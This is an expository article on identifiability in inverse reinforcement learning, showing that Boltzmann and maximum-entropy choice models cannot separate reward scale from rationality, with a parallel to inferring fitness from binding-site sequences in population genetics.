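# Separating Reward from Rationality When Inferring an Objective from Boltzmann Behaviour

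## Boltzmann choice, fitness and the question of identifiability

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. Most methods allow for agents that do not always do what is best by their own standards, and this creates a problem even with only two options. Suppose an observer watches an agent choose between A and B many times, and the agent picks A 73% of the time. The observer cannot tell from these choices alone whether the agent prefers A only slightly and acts on that preference very consistently, or prefers A by a wide margin and chooses carelessly.

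Population geneticists meet the same problem when they infer selection from DNA. If one version of a short sequence turns up more often than mutation alone would produce, natural selection has presumably favoured it. But a small advantage in a large population can leave the same trace as a large advantage in a small one, because chance has less effect in larger populations.

### Reward, policy and the Boltzmann model

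The observer wants to infer the agent's reward, a number for each outcome that is higher for outcomes the agent values more. Engineers who train a machine to maximise a reward usually write the reward down themselves, which is hard to do well. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what function would suit a household robot, or a car in a busy city. IRL instead infers the reward from what people do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this idea well beyond deliberate demonstrations. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the act is a choice between two outcomes and gives evidence about the reward.

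To draw such inferences the observer needs a rule that links reward to choice. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, or softmax:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta r_j)}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward of option i, and the rationality parameter β multiplies every reward. At β = 0 all options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best option, and in the limit the agent always chooses it. Some authors use the inverse, λ = 1/β, and call it the temperature, because the formula was first used in physics, where a hotter system spreads more evenly over its states.

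With two options the model reduces to a statement about odds:

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(r_A - r_B)$$

If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Under Boltzmann choice, this logarithm equals β times the reward difference between A and B. A difference of 0.1 with β = 10 fits the agent's behaviour, and so does a difference of 10 with β = 0.1. This ambiguity is called the scale confound, and it arises because multiplying reward by any positive c and dividing β by c leaves every choice probability unchanged.

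Most agents of interest make a sequence of choices in which early ones affect what comes later. The standard description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In an MDP, the Boltzmann model applies to Q(s, a), the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking a in s and continuing from there, so π(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)).

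Q depends on what "carrying on from there" means. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a Q that assumes optimal behaviour from then on from a Q that accounts for the agent's future mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work mainly with a "soft" Q, which also includes a bonus for spreading choices evenly. These versions can imply different rewards for the same behaviour, but the scale confound affects all of them.

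### Where the model comes from

The formula entered the study of choice through psychology, when Duncan Luce proposed his Choice Axiom in 1959. The axiom requires that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that the axiom holds exactly when each option has a number v such that the probability of choosing it is its v divided by the sum of the v's available. Setting v = exp(βr) gives the Boltzmann model. Choices determine the v's up to multiplication by a constant, which is harmless because it amounts to adding a constant to every reward. But β and r enter v only as a product, and the axiom provides no way to separate them.

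In 1927, L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option produces a momentary impression in the chooser's mind, equal to its true value plus random noise, and that the person picks the option with the largest impression. The model's predictions are close to Luce's if the noise is normally distributed, and Holman and Marley showed that they match exactly if it is double exponential (or Gumbel). Yellott proved that no other distribution gives an exact match if the noise is independent across options and the experiment includes choices among three options as well as two. He also showed that Thurstone's noise must be double exponential if replacing every option with k identical copies never changes the chance of choosing each kind. For example, someone offered k cups of coffee, k cups of tea and k glasses of milk would be equally likely to end up with coffee for every k.

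Daniel McFadden brought the formula into economics in the 1970s and explained the noise differently. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists took choice to be random in itself, whereas McFadden treated each person as a deterministic maximiser and attributed the randomness to what the analyst cannot see, such as unrecorded tastes. β is then inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the unseen part of the reward. On this reading, a low β reflects the analyst's ignorance rather than the agent's irrationality, so "rationality parameter" is a misnomer.

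Computer scientists took up the problem later. Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000 and implicitly assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. Rawat and Rust describe two probabilistic successors. In Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the observer starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it according to how probable the observed actions are under each function, given the Boltzmann model. This approach treats the noise as the agent's error. In maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues developed between 2008 and 2010, the observer records how much of each relevant feature the demonstrator accumulates (miles of motorway, say) and finds the most random policy that accumulates the same amounts. The result is a Boltzmann policy whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. The derivation has no separate β because it fixes the temperature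 at 1. Ziebart and colleagues nevertheless predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample of Pittsburgh taxi journeys, so at least some useful predictions don't require knowing β.

### Why a fallible agent might choose this way

Luce's axiom and Thurstone's noise lead to the exponential form without explaining why limited rationality should produce it. Jeon and colleagues offer a justification from entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Suppose the observer knows only that the agent does fairly well: on average its reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many choice rules have that average. The one with the highest entropy builds in the least beyond it. To find it, maximise the entropy while holding Σ pᵢrᵢ at the known average and Σ pᵢ at 1. With a multiplier β on the average reward and κ on the total probability,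 setting the derivative for each pᵢ to zero gives

$$-\log p_i - 1 + \beta r_i - \kappa = 0,$$

and hence pᵢ proportional to exp(βrᵢ). The rationality parameter is the multiplier on the reward constraint, and a larger shortfall ε means a smaller β.

An agent choosing among three options with rewards 2, 1 and 0 can get an expected reward of 1.5 in more than one way. It could split its choices evenly between the top two, or choose the best option three times in four and the worst the rest of the time. The maximum-entropy rule instead gives every option some probability, and better options more. Here the probabilities are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, with β about 0.83. If the rewards and the expected reward all double, the probabilities stay the same and β halves.

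Cundy and Filan summarise a related argument from Ortega and Braun (2013), in which deliberation reduces the agent's reward. The agent starts out indifferent among its actions and loses reward in proportion to the relative entropy between its new distribution over actions and the original one. Its optimal policy is then a Boltzmann policy, and λ is the amount of reward it loses per unit of deliberation, measured by relative entropy.

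These arguments make the model a sensible default, but they do not establish that people or animals err in this way. An observer who knows more than an average has no reason to stop at the maximum-entropy rule, and Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone should care about a policy's entropy in itself. They point to a model by Matějka and McKay in which entropy represents the cost of acquiring information, but that model covers a single decision and does not readily extend to a sequence.

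### Fitness, drift and binding sites

A cell switches its genes on and off with the help of transcription factors, proteins that attach to short stretches of DNA, called binding sites, near the genes they control. Haldane, Manhart and Morozov (2013), in *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, put the typical length of a site at 5 to 25 DNA letters. The same factor can bind to a wide range of sequences. Berg, Willmann and Lässig (2004), in *Adaptive evolution of transcription factor binding sites*, report that its sites differ from one another in about 20–30% of the letters that matter.

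How tightly a factor holds on depends on the binding energy E of the sequence, with lower energy meaning tighter binding. To a good approximation each letter makes its own contribution and E is the sum. The factor occupies the site with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(b(E - \mu))}$$

where μ depends on how much of the factor the cell contains, and b is the binding inverse temperature, about 1.69 per kcal/mol at room temperature. This is a two-option Boltzmann model in its own right, bound against unbound, except that its temperature is one a thermometer can measure.

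Fitness, F, is the relative reproductive success of organisms with a given DNA sequence, or genotype. Biologists estimate it from survival, numbers of offspring or growth rates. A binding site affects fitness through how well it binds, so in *Energy-dependent fitness*, Mustonen, Kinney and colleagues (2008) chose binding energy as the trait to study in yeast.

Mutation changes letters at random, at a rate of about two per billion per generation in the fruit fly *Drosophila*. If it acted alone, it would eventually produce what geneticists call the neutral distribution of sequences. Selection makes fitter variants spread. Random drift is change due to luck. In a finite population, some organisms leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, so a good variant can die out and a slightly bad one can take over. Drift is stronger in smaller populations. Geneticists express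 its strength as an effective population size, N, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. Berg and colleagues give values of N of around 10⁹ for viruses, 10⁶ for *Drosophila* and 10⁴ to 10⁵ for vertebrates.

The fate of a new variant depends on its fitness advantage multiplied by the population size N. For an advantage of one part in a hundred thousand, this product is 10 in *Drosophila*, and by the formula that Berg and colleagues use, such variants take over the population about twenty times as often as neutral ones. In a vertebrate with N = 10⁴, the product is 0.1, and the same advantage makes hardly any difference.

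Haldane and colleagues make the parallel with choice precise. In the evolutionary steady state, the probability of finding a sequence is proportional to its neutral probability times exp(ν log F). Log fitness, log F, takes the place of reward, and the scaling population size ν, which is proportional to effective population size, takes the place of β. The parallel is only mathematical, since a population has no aims to pursue well or badly. For binding sites, the scaled selection strength S = ν(1 − f₀) measures selection relative to drift, where f₀ is the fitness of an organism whose site is never bound, relative to 1 for one whose site is always bound.

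### What identifiability means

A quantity is identifiable if the probability distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that no two values of it predict the same distribution. Rawat and Rust ask whether the map from reward, discount factor and transition probabilities to a policy can be inverted. Kaufmann and colleagues count the general failure to recover rewards robustly from demonstrations among the inherent difficulties of IRL.

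More data would not solve this problem, because it only makes the estimate of the product β(r_A − r_B) more precise. After 100 choices, 73 of them for A, the estimate is 0.99 with a standard error of 0.23. After 10,000 choices in the same proportion, the standard error falls to 0.02, but β = 10 and β = 0.1 still fit equally well if the reward difference is rescaled to match. A Bayesian observer still gets a probability distribution for β, but once the product is known, only the prior determines how to divide it between β and the reward difference.

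Yellott gives an example from Thurstone's model with normal noise. The model's parameters include the mean, variance and correlation of the noise, but every admissible setting of them makes the same predictions as independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, provided the values of the options are rescaled to match. No choice experiment, however large, could favour one setting over another. His work also shows that identifiability depends on the kind of data. For example, the double exponential distribution can be identified from choices among three options but not from any number of pairwise choices. The remedy for an unidentifiable quantity, where there is one, is therefore a different kind of observation or an added assumption.

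The question in both fields is then whether an observer with unlimited records of an agent's choices, or of the sequences evolution has left at binding sites, can recover how much better one option is than another separately from how reliably the better one prevails. If not, the next question is what further knowledge would separate the two.

Symbols change meaning from paper to paper in this literature. β is the rationality parameter for Jeon and colleagues, the discount factor for Rawat and Rust, and the inverse temperature of binding in the yeast papers. The table uses one letter for each quantity.

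| Quantity | Symbol | Conflicting usage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality parameter | β | σ in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences account |
| Temperature, 1/β | λ | σ in Rawat and Rust |
| Discount factor | γ | β in Rawat and Rust |
| Scaling population size | ν | none |
| Scaled selection strength, ν(1 − f₀) | S | γ in Haldane and colleagues |
| Binding inverse temperature | b | β in Haldane and colleagues |

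## Working out what observed choices leave undetermined

### A single choice

An agent that values three options at 2, 1 and 0 and follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 chooses them with probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An agent that values them at 20, 10 and 0 and has β = 0.1 chooses with exactly the same probabilities, because the exponents βrᵢ are 2, 1 and 0 for both.

If an observer knows these probabilities exactly and tries to infer the rewards, the log-odds of one option over another equal β times the difference between their rewards, as in the two-option case. The log-odds are 1 for the first option over the second and 1 for the second over the third. They must then be 2 for the first over the third, so this third value adds no information. The observer has two independent numbers and four unknowns (three rewards and β), and therefore cannot determine the scale of the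 rewards or a constant added to all of them. More options would not help, since n options give n − 1 independent log-odds and n + 1 unknowns.

The observer can still recover ratios of reward differences, because β cancels from them. Here the first option's reward exceeds the second's by exactly as much as the second's exceeds the third's, whatever β is. A perfectly consistent agent's choices would reveal less, because they would only rank the options. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for comparisons between courses of action, which contain strictly more information about reward when they are made with Boltzmann noise than when they are noiseless.

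The extra information comes from the form of the noise, in which worse mistakes are rarer. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the best action most of the time and otherwise picks at random, so its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

### Two models of a noisy planner

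An observer sees a long run of states and actions from an agent in a Markov decision process. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the observer can then recover both the policy π(a|s) and the transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) by counting, provided every state-action pair keeps recurring. The difficulty is inferring the reward from the policy.

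The answer depends on which action values the agent puts into the softmax. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy uses the optimal action values Q\*, which satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Such an agent makes mistakes, but it values each action as if it would make none from then on. A *maximum-causal-entropy* (MCE) policy uses soft action values instead, which satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

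$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')\big)$$

The logarithm of the sum of exponentials, divided by β, is a smoothed maximum. With k actions, it exceeds the largest action value by at most (1/β) log k, and this excess shrinks to zero as β grows. It appears because an MCE agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r + λH, where H is the entropy of its policy in the current state and λ = 1/β is the temperature. So β affects both how an MCE agent plans and how it chooses actions.

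*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) motivates the second model with a choice between two train routes. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection but slower otherwise. A fallible traveller may sensibly prefer the direct train even though a perfect one would not. The entropy term roughly captures this preference for plans that tolerate mistakes.

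The two models can predict very different behaviour from the same rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while another gives 0.5 and leads to a state with ten actions, each of which gives no reward and ends the episode. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes the first action 62% of the time. An MCE agent takes it only 17% of the time, because it values having ten actions to choose from at log 10, or about 2.3, even though none of them gives any reward. An observer who assumed the wrong model could even misjudge which option yields more reward.

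### Why no environment reveals the scale

Both models nevertheless share the scale confound. Multiply the reward by a positive number c and divide β by c. For the Boltzmann-rational agent, try cQ\* as the new set of action values. The right-hand side of its equation becomes

$$c\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} c\,Q^*(s',a') = c\,Q^*(s,a)$$

so cQ\* satisfies the equation for the new reward. The equation has only one solution, so these are the new optimal action values. The exponents in the softmax are (β/c)(cQ\*) = βQ\*, as before, and the policy does not change.

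For the MCE agent, try cQ_soft. The right-hand side is now

$$c\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \frac{c}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} \exp\Big(\frac{\beta}{c}\, c\,Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')\Big)$$

The two c's inside the exponential cancel and the c's outside factor out, leaving c times the old right-hand side, which is cQ_soft. The soft Bellman equation also has a single solution, so the policy is again the same.

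A shorter argument works for the MCE agent. Multiplying both r and λ by c multiplies r + λH by c, which doesn't change which policy maximises it. The same argument holds if any other term that rewards randomness replaces entropy, as long as the observer doesn't know the weight the agent gives that term.

Neither proof assumes anything about the transition probabilities or the discount factor. An agent with reward r and rationality β therefore behaves exactly like one with reward cr and rationality β/c in every environment and at every discount factor. Even an observer who could change the environment at will, and watch the agent forever in each version, could not learn the scale of its reward. This remains true if β varies between environments, because dividing every β by the same c cancels the rescaling of the reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse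 Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set the temperature to 1 because they cannot separate it from the scale of reward using the data, and they report all rewards in the resulting units.

### Potential shaping

In a single choice, the observer can add one constant to every reward without changing the choice probabilities. In a sequential problem, the softmax compares only actions available in the same state, so the observer can add a different constant to the action values in each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a given β, no other change to the action values leaves the policy unchanged.

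A shift in action values is not the same as a shift in reward, however. If an agent starts to receive a bonus for every action it takes in some state, its choices within that state may stay the same, but it now has a reason to go there. To keep behaviour unchanged, the observer has to charge the agent for the bonus on its way in. Potential shaping does this. It replaces the reward with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

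where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state (except that it must be zero in states where the episode has ended). Reward here may depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the transformation in 1999 and proved that it preserves optimal policies in every environment.

It works because the extra terms cancel. The agent receives γΦ(s′) for reaching s′ and gives up Φ(s′) one step later, which is worth exactly γΦ(s′) at the time of the first payment. Along a whole path that starts in s₀, only the first term survives:

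$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Everything the agent might do from s₀ loses the same amount, so its comparisons between actions do not change. Skalse and colleagues show that the soft action values also fall by Φ(s) in each state s, so the result also holds for MCE agents.

### Redistribution over next states

If reward depends on the next state, there is a second additive ambiguity. An agent does not know the next state when it chooses an action, so only the action's expected reward matters to it. Skalse and colleagues call a change in reward an S′-redistribution if it keeps this expectation fixed for every state and action.

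Suppose someone cycles to work when the chance of rain is 50%. Arriving dry might be worth 10 to them and arriving wet 0, both might be worth 5, or they might love the rain and value arriving dry at 0 and arriving wet at 10. In all three cases cycling has an expected reward of 5, so their choice between the bicycle and the bus looks the same. If the chance of rain rose to 90%, the expected rewards would be 1, 5 and 9, and their behaviour would start to differ between the cases.

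Redistribution can also change the rewards for transitions that never happen, since these contribute nothing to the expected reward. The ambiguity disappears if the observer assumes that reward depends only on the state and the action, as many papers do. But this implies that the cyclist does not care about arriving wet as such, which may be false.

### The theorem for a known β

Skalse and colleagues prove that this list of additive ambiguities is complete. For a given environment and β, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when potential shaping and next-state redistribution can turn one into the other. The same holds for MCE policies. If the observer sees only the agent's path and not its full policy, rewards in parts of the environment the agent cannot reach are also undetermined.

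The core of the proof for Boltzmann-rational agents is an inversion much like the one for a single choice. In each state the most probable action, a\*, must be the best one. For any other action a,

$$Q^*(s,a^*) - Q^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(a^*|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

The observer can work out how far each action falls short of the best one. Any two rewards that produce all the same shortfalls differ only by shaping and redistribution.

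The proof uses the known rationality parameter β in the factor 1/β, but the result extends to the case where the observer does not know β. Suppose reward r₁ with β₁ and reward r₂ with β₂ lead to the same policy. By the scale confound, the second agent behaves like one with reward (β₂/β₁)r₂ and rationality β₁. The theorem then applies because both agents have the same β, so (β₂/β₁)r₂ differs from r₁ only by shaping and redistribution. Not knowing β therefore adds exactly one ambiguity, multiplication of the reward by a positive number.

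### A formula for every compatible reward

For MCE agents whose reward depends only on the state and action, Cao and colleagues give all the compatible rewards in a single formula:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

For any function v of the state, exactly one reward reproduces the policy and has v as its soft value function. The soft value of a state s is the largest expected discounted sum of reward and entropy bonus that the agent can get from s.

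To check the formula, take v(s) as the soft value of each state. The soft value of action a is then r(s, a) plus the discounted expectation of v(s′), which by the formula equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Dividing by λ and taking the exponential gives π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). Since the probabilities π(a|s) sum to 1 over the actions, these terms sum to exp(v(s)/λ), as the soft Bellman equation requires for v(s) to be the state's soft value. Dividing each term by the sum gives back π(a|s).

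The last two terms of the formula are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over next states, so Cao and colleagues' result agrees with Skalse and colleagues' theorem. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same formula for environments with a continuum of states.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or n(k − 1) in all, which leaves n numbers undetermined, one value v(s) for each state. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the observer has 300 facts about 400 rewards. If the temperature is also unknown, the number of missing quantities rises from 100 to 101. (A policy that picks every action equally often is an exception, since a constant reward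 fits it at any temperature.)

On their account, the observer cannot tell immediate reward apart from the value of future states. An action may be attractive because it gives reward now or because it leads to valuable states, and Q contains only the total.

### The log-policy as a reward

The simplest choice in the formula is v = 0 everywhere, which gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s)$$

So the logarithm of the policy, multiplied by the temperature, is a reward that explains the policy. This reward is zero for an action the agent is certain to take and more negative the less likely the action is.

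A reward of λ log π(a|s) reproduces the observed policy π because it makes every state worth zero. In any state, the agent's expected immediate reward is λ Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which equals −λH and cancels the entropy bonus of λH. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one future to another, and it chooses by a softmax of log π(a|s), which is π(a|s) itself. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods in the maximum-entropy tradition tacitly take the value function v to be constant, and so treat the demonstrator as an agent that considers only the immediate reward of its next action.

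A Boltzmann-rational agent gets no entropy bonus, so its log-policy needs a correction. For every state to have value zero, the best action in each state must have reward zero. The reward λ log(π(a|s)/π(a\*|s)) achieves this, where a\* is again the most probable action.

The observer can therefore fit these models perfectly to any policy that gives every action some probability, even if the agent has no objective. Unless the observer has restricted the reward in advance, a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence that the agent plans or that its mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern.

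The log-policy is still useful for comparing policies. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, at temperature 1, replacing the true reward with the log-policy shifts every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The differences between policies are therefore correct. For example, an analyst who had watched how a physiotherapy patient spends the day could work out how much better one routine would suit that patient than another, without deciding which compatible reward is the true one. The answer would be in units of the patient's temperature, so if λ were really 5 on some scale of interest, all the differences on that scale would be five times as large.

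### An example with two states

An animal moves between two feeding patches. At each step it takes one of two paths. From either patch, one path always leads to patch 1 and the other to patch 2. The observer finds that the animal heads for patch 1 with probability 0.9, whichever patch it is in. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and treat the animal as an MCE agent. Three choices of v give three very different accounts of what it wants.

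| Values v of patches 1 and 2 | In 1, heads for 1 | In 1, heads for 2 | In 2, heads for 1 | In 2, heads for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 9.00 and 4.61 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 0 | 4.89 | 7.70 | −5.11 | −2.30 |

The first row is the log-policy. Under this reward, the animal dislikes taking the path to patch 2 and cares about nothing else. In the second row, the paths don't matter, and the animal gets 4.39 for each step that it begins in patch 1, perhaps because there is food there. In the third row, heading for patch 2 gives about 2.8 more immediate reward from either patch, but the animal usually passes this up because being in patch 1 at the next step is worth so much more.

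All three rewards produce the 90% figure exactly. The Boltzmann-rational model would allow the same three, up to a constant, because the animal's most likely action has the same probability in both patches. When an agent is more predictable in some states than in others, the two models generally imply different sets of rewards.

Now suppose the observer swaps the two paths, so that each leads to the other patch. An animal with the first reward keeps to its favourite path and ends up in patch 2 nine times out of ten. An animal with the second reward changes paths and still reaches patch 1 nine times out of ten. So a new environment can settle which of the two rewards is right. But an animal that gets a reward of 43.9 in patch 1 and has a temperature of 10 behaves the same as the animal in the second row, both before and after the swap.

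### What published theorems assume about temperature

Most published results on identifiability in IRL assume that the temperature λ is known, so they concern only the additive ambiguities. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and they show that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments then determines the reward up to an additive constant. If λ is unknown, the same data determine the reward only up to an additive constant and a positive factor, because λ multiplies every log-probability in their equations.

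Other authors make the assumption less visibly. Belomestny and colleagues list the temperature among the known components of the decision problem. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that change over time and adds the entropy to the reward without a coefficient, which fixes λ at 1. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents that discount the future hyperbolically, as people seem to, and treats β, like the transition probabilities, as part of the model that the observer assumes.

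These theorems are correct, and fixing the temperature is harmless when only the ranking of policies matters, but it is easy to read too much into them. For example, a table of transformations in Skalse and colleagues' paper shows that multiplying the reward by a positive number generally changes a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy but never changes an optimal one. This is correct for a fixed β. If the rewards in the opening example double from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 while β stays at 1, the probabilities move from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. An observer who did not know β could not distinguish this from a doubling of β with the rewards unchanged.

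The same caution applies to the strongest identifiability result in their paper, which concerns a person who compares short stretches of behaviour with Boltzmann noise. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, with no shaping, no redistribution and not even an additive constant left over. They get rid of the constant by letting the person compare a single step with an empty stretch, which has a total reward of zero. If the person prefers the step with probability P, its reward is

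$$r(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

The factor 1/β remains, so an observer who does not know β can recover these rewards only up to a common positive factor.

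## Inferring fitness from transcription factor binding sites

### How rare mutations lead to a steady state

The Boltzmann model is usually an assumption when applied to an agent, but the same form follows for an evolving population from how mutations arise and spread, as long as mutations are rare.

In a population of N organisms, a new mutation at a binding site of L letters eventually either fixes, meaning every organism carries it, or dies out. Nearly all die out quickly. A mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1/N chance of fixing, which takes about N generations, so on average a new mutation takes only about log N generations to fix or die out. If u is the mutation rate per letter per generation, new mutations appear at the site about every 1/(LNu) generations. When this interval is much longer than log N, each mutation fixes or dies out before the next one appears. For a ten-letter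 site in a population of 1,000, Haldane and colleagues calculate that this requires u to be well below 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

Under this condition all the organisms have the same sequence nearly all the time, and the population as a whole jumps from one genotype to another. The rate of jumps from g to g′ is the rate at which mutants appear times the probability φ that a mutant fixes:

$$W(g \to g') = N\,u(g \to g')\;\phi\!\left(\frac{F(g')}{F(g)}\right)$$

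Here φ depends only on the ratio of the two fitnesses, because an organism's success in a population of constant size depends on how it compares with the others.

After a long time, the probability P(g) of finding the population at genotype g stops changing. If the process is reversible in time, this steady state also satisfies detailed balance, so that jumps from g to g′ are as frequent as jumps back:

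$$P(g)\,W(g \to g') = P(g')\,W(g' \to g)$$

The neutral distribution P₀ satisfies the same equation without the fixation probabilities, since without selection every mutant has the same chance of fixing. Dividing one equation by the other, and writing x for F(g′)/F(g), gives

$$\frac{P(g')}{P(g)} = \frac{P_0(g')}{P_0(g)} \cdot \frac{\phi(x)}{\phi(1/x)}$$

The last factor has to be a power of x. To see this, add a third genotype that is y times as fit as g′, and therefore xy times as fit as g. The factor for going from g to the third genotype must equal the product of the factors for the two steps, and only powers of the fitness ratio multiply in this way. Calling the exponent ν gives the steady state:

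$$P(g) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(g)\,F(g)^{\nu}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since F^ν = exp(ν log F), this is a Boltzmann distribution weighted by P₀.

The value of ν depends on the details of reproduction. In the approximation that Berg and colleagues use, a variant whose log fitness is higher by Δ replaces the old one at a rate of

$$u\,\frac{2N\Delta}{1 - e^{-2N\Delta}}$$

and the ratio of this rate to the reverse one, with −Δ in place of Δ, is exp(2NΔ). So ν is about 2N. Haldane and colleagues give 2(N − 1) for the Wright–Fisher model, in which the whole population reproduces at once, and N − 1 for the Moran model, in which one organism at a time reproduces and another dies. If the death comes before the birth, the fixation formula in Sharma, Das and colleagues (2025), *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution*, implies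 N − 2. Many models are not exactly reversible, but the steady state has this form to a very good approximation in those too.

*The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) showed that the analogy with thermodynamics is mathematically precise. Biologists have since applied the same formula well beyond single binding sites. For instance, *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* (Friedlander, Prizak and colleagues, 2017) uses it to study how two copies of a duplicated transcription factor come to regulate different genes.

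The neutral distribution matters because good sequences are rare. A ten-letter site has about a million possible sequences. One matches the factor's preferred sequence exactly, 30 have one mismatch and 405 have two. Suppose all sequences are equally likely under mutation alone and each mismatch lowers ν log F by 2. The perfect sequence is then e² (about 7.4) times as likely as any particular sequence with one mismatch, but there are 30 of those. A typical site therefore has about three mismatches, even though selection favours having none.

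The formula fails in very large populations, where several variants always coexist. Drift hardly matters there, and mutation keeps the population from settling on the best sequence. Berg and colleagues report that for a simple fitness curve with a plateau, the steady state there depends only on the ratio of the selective advantage to the mutation rate. The data would therefore still determine only a ratio, though a different one.

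### Recovering log fitness

Taking logarithms of the steady state and rearranging gives

$$\log \frac{P(g)}{P_0(g)} = \nu \log F(g) - \log Z$$

An observer who knows how common each sequence is at functional sites and how common it would be under mutation alone can take the log of the ratio, which equals log fitness multiplied by an unknown ν and shifted by an unknown log Z. This requires no assumption about the shape of F.

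For example, suppose one group of sequences makes up 10% of functional sites but only 0.1% of neutral sequences, and another makes up 5% of functional sites and 1% of neutral sequences. The log ratios are 4.6 and 1.6, so ν times the difference in log fitness is 3.0. If ν is 1,000, the first group would be about 0.3% fitter than the second. If ν is 1,000,000, it would be about 0.0003% fitter.

The shift is harmless because only relative fitness affects which variants spread. The factor ν is the scale confound again. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* makes this point in a more general setting. It keeps population size separate from an "evolutionary temperature", and the probability of a state depends only on the product of population size and the inverse of that temperature. Potential shaping has no counterpart here, because whether a mutant fixes depends on its current fitness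 and not on the further mutations it makes possible. The problem therefore resembles a single choice with very many options.

An observer cannot watch one site for millions of years, so researchers usually collect all the sites for one factor in one genome and treat them as independent draws from the same steady state. This assumes that selection is similar at all the sites and has been steady for long enough. A few hundred sites are still far too few to estimate the probability of each of a million sequences. But if fitness depends on the sequence only through its binding energy E, the observer can pool sequences with the same energy and apply the formula to the distributions P(E) and P₀(E).

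### Abf1 sites in four species of yeast

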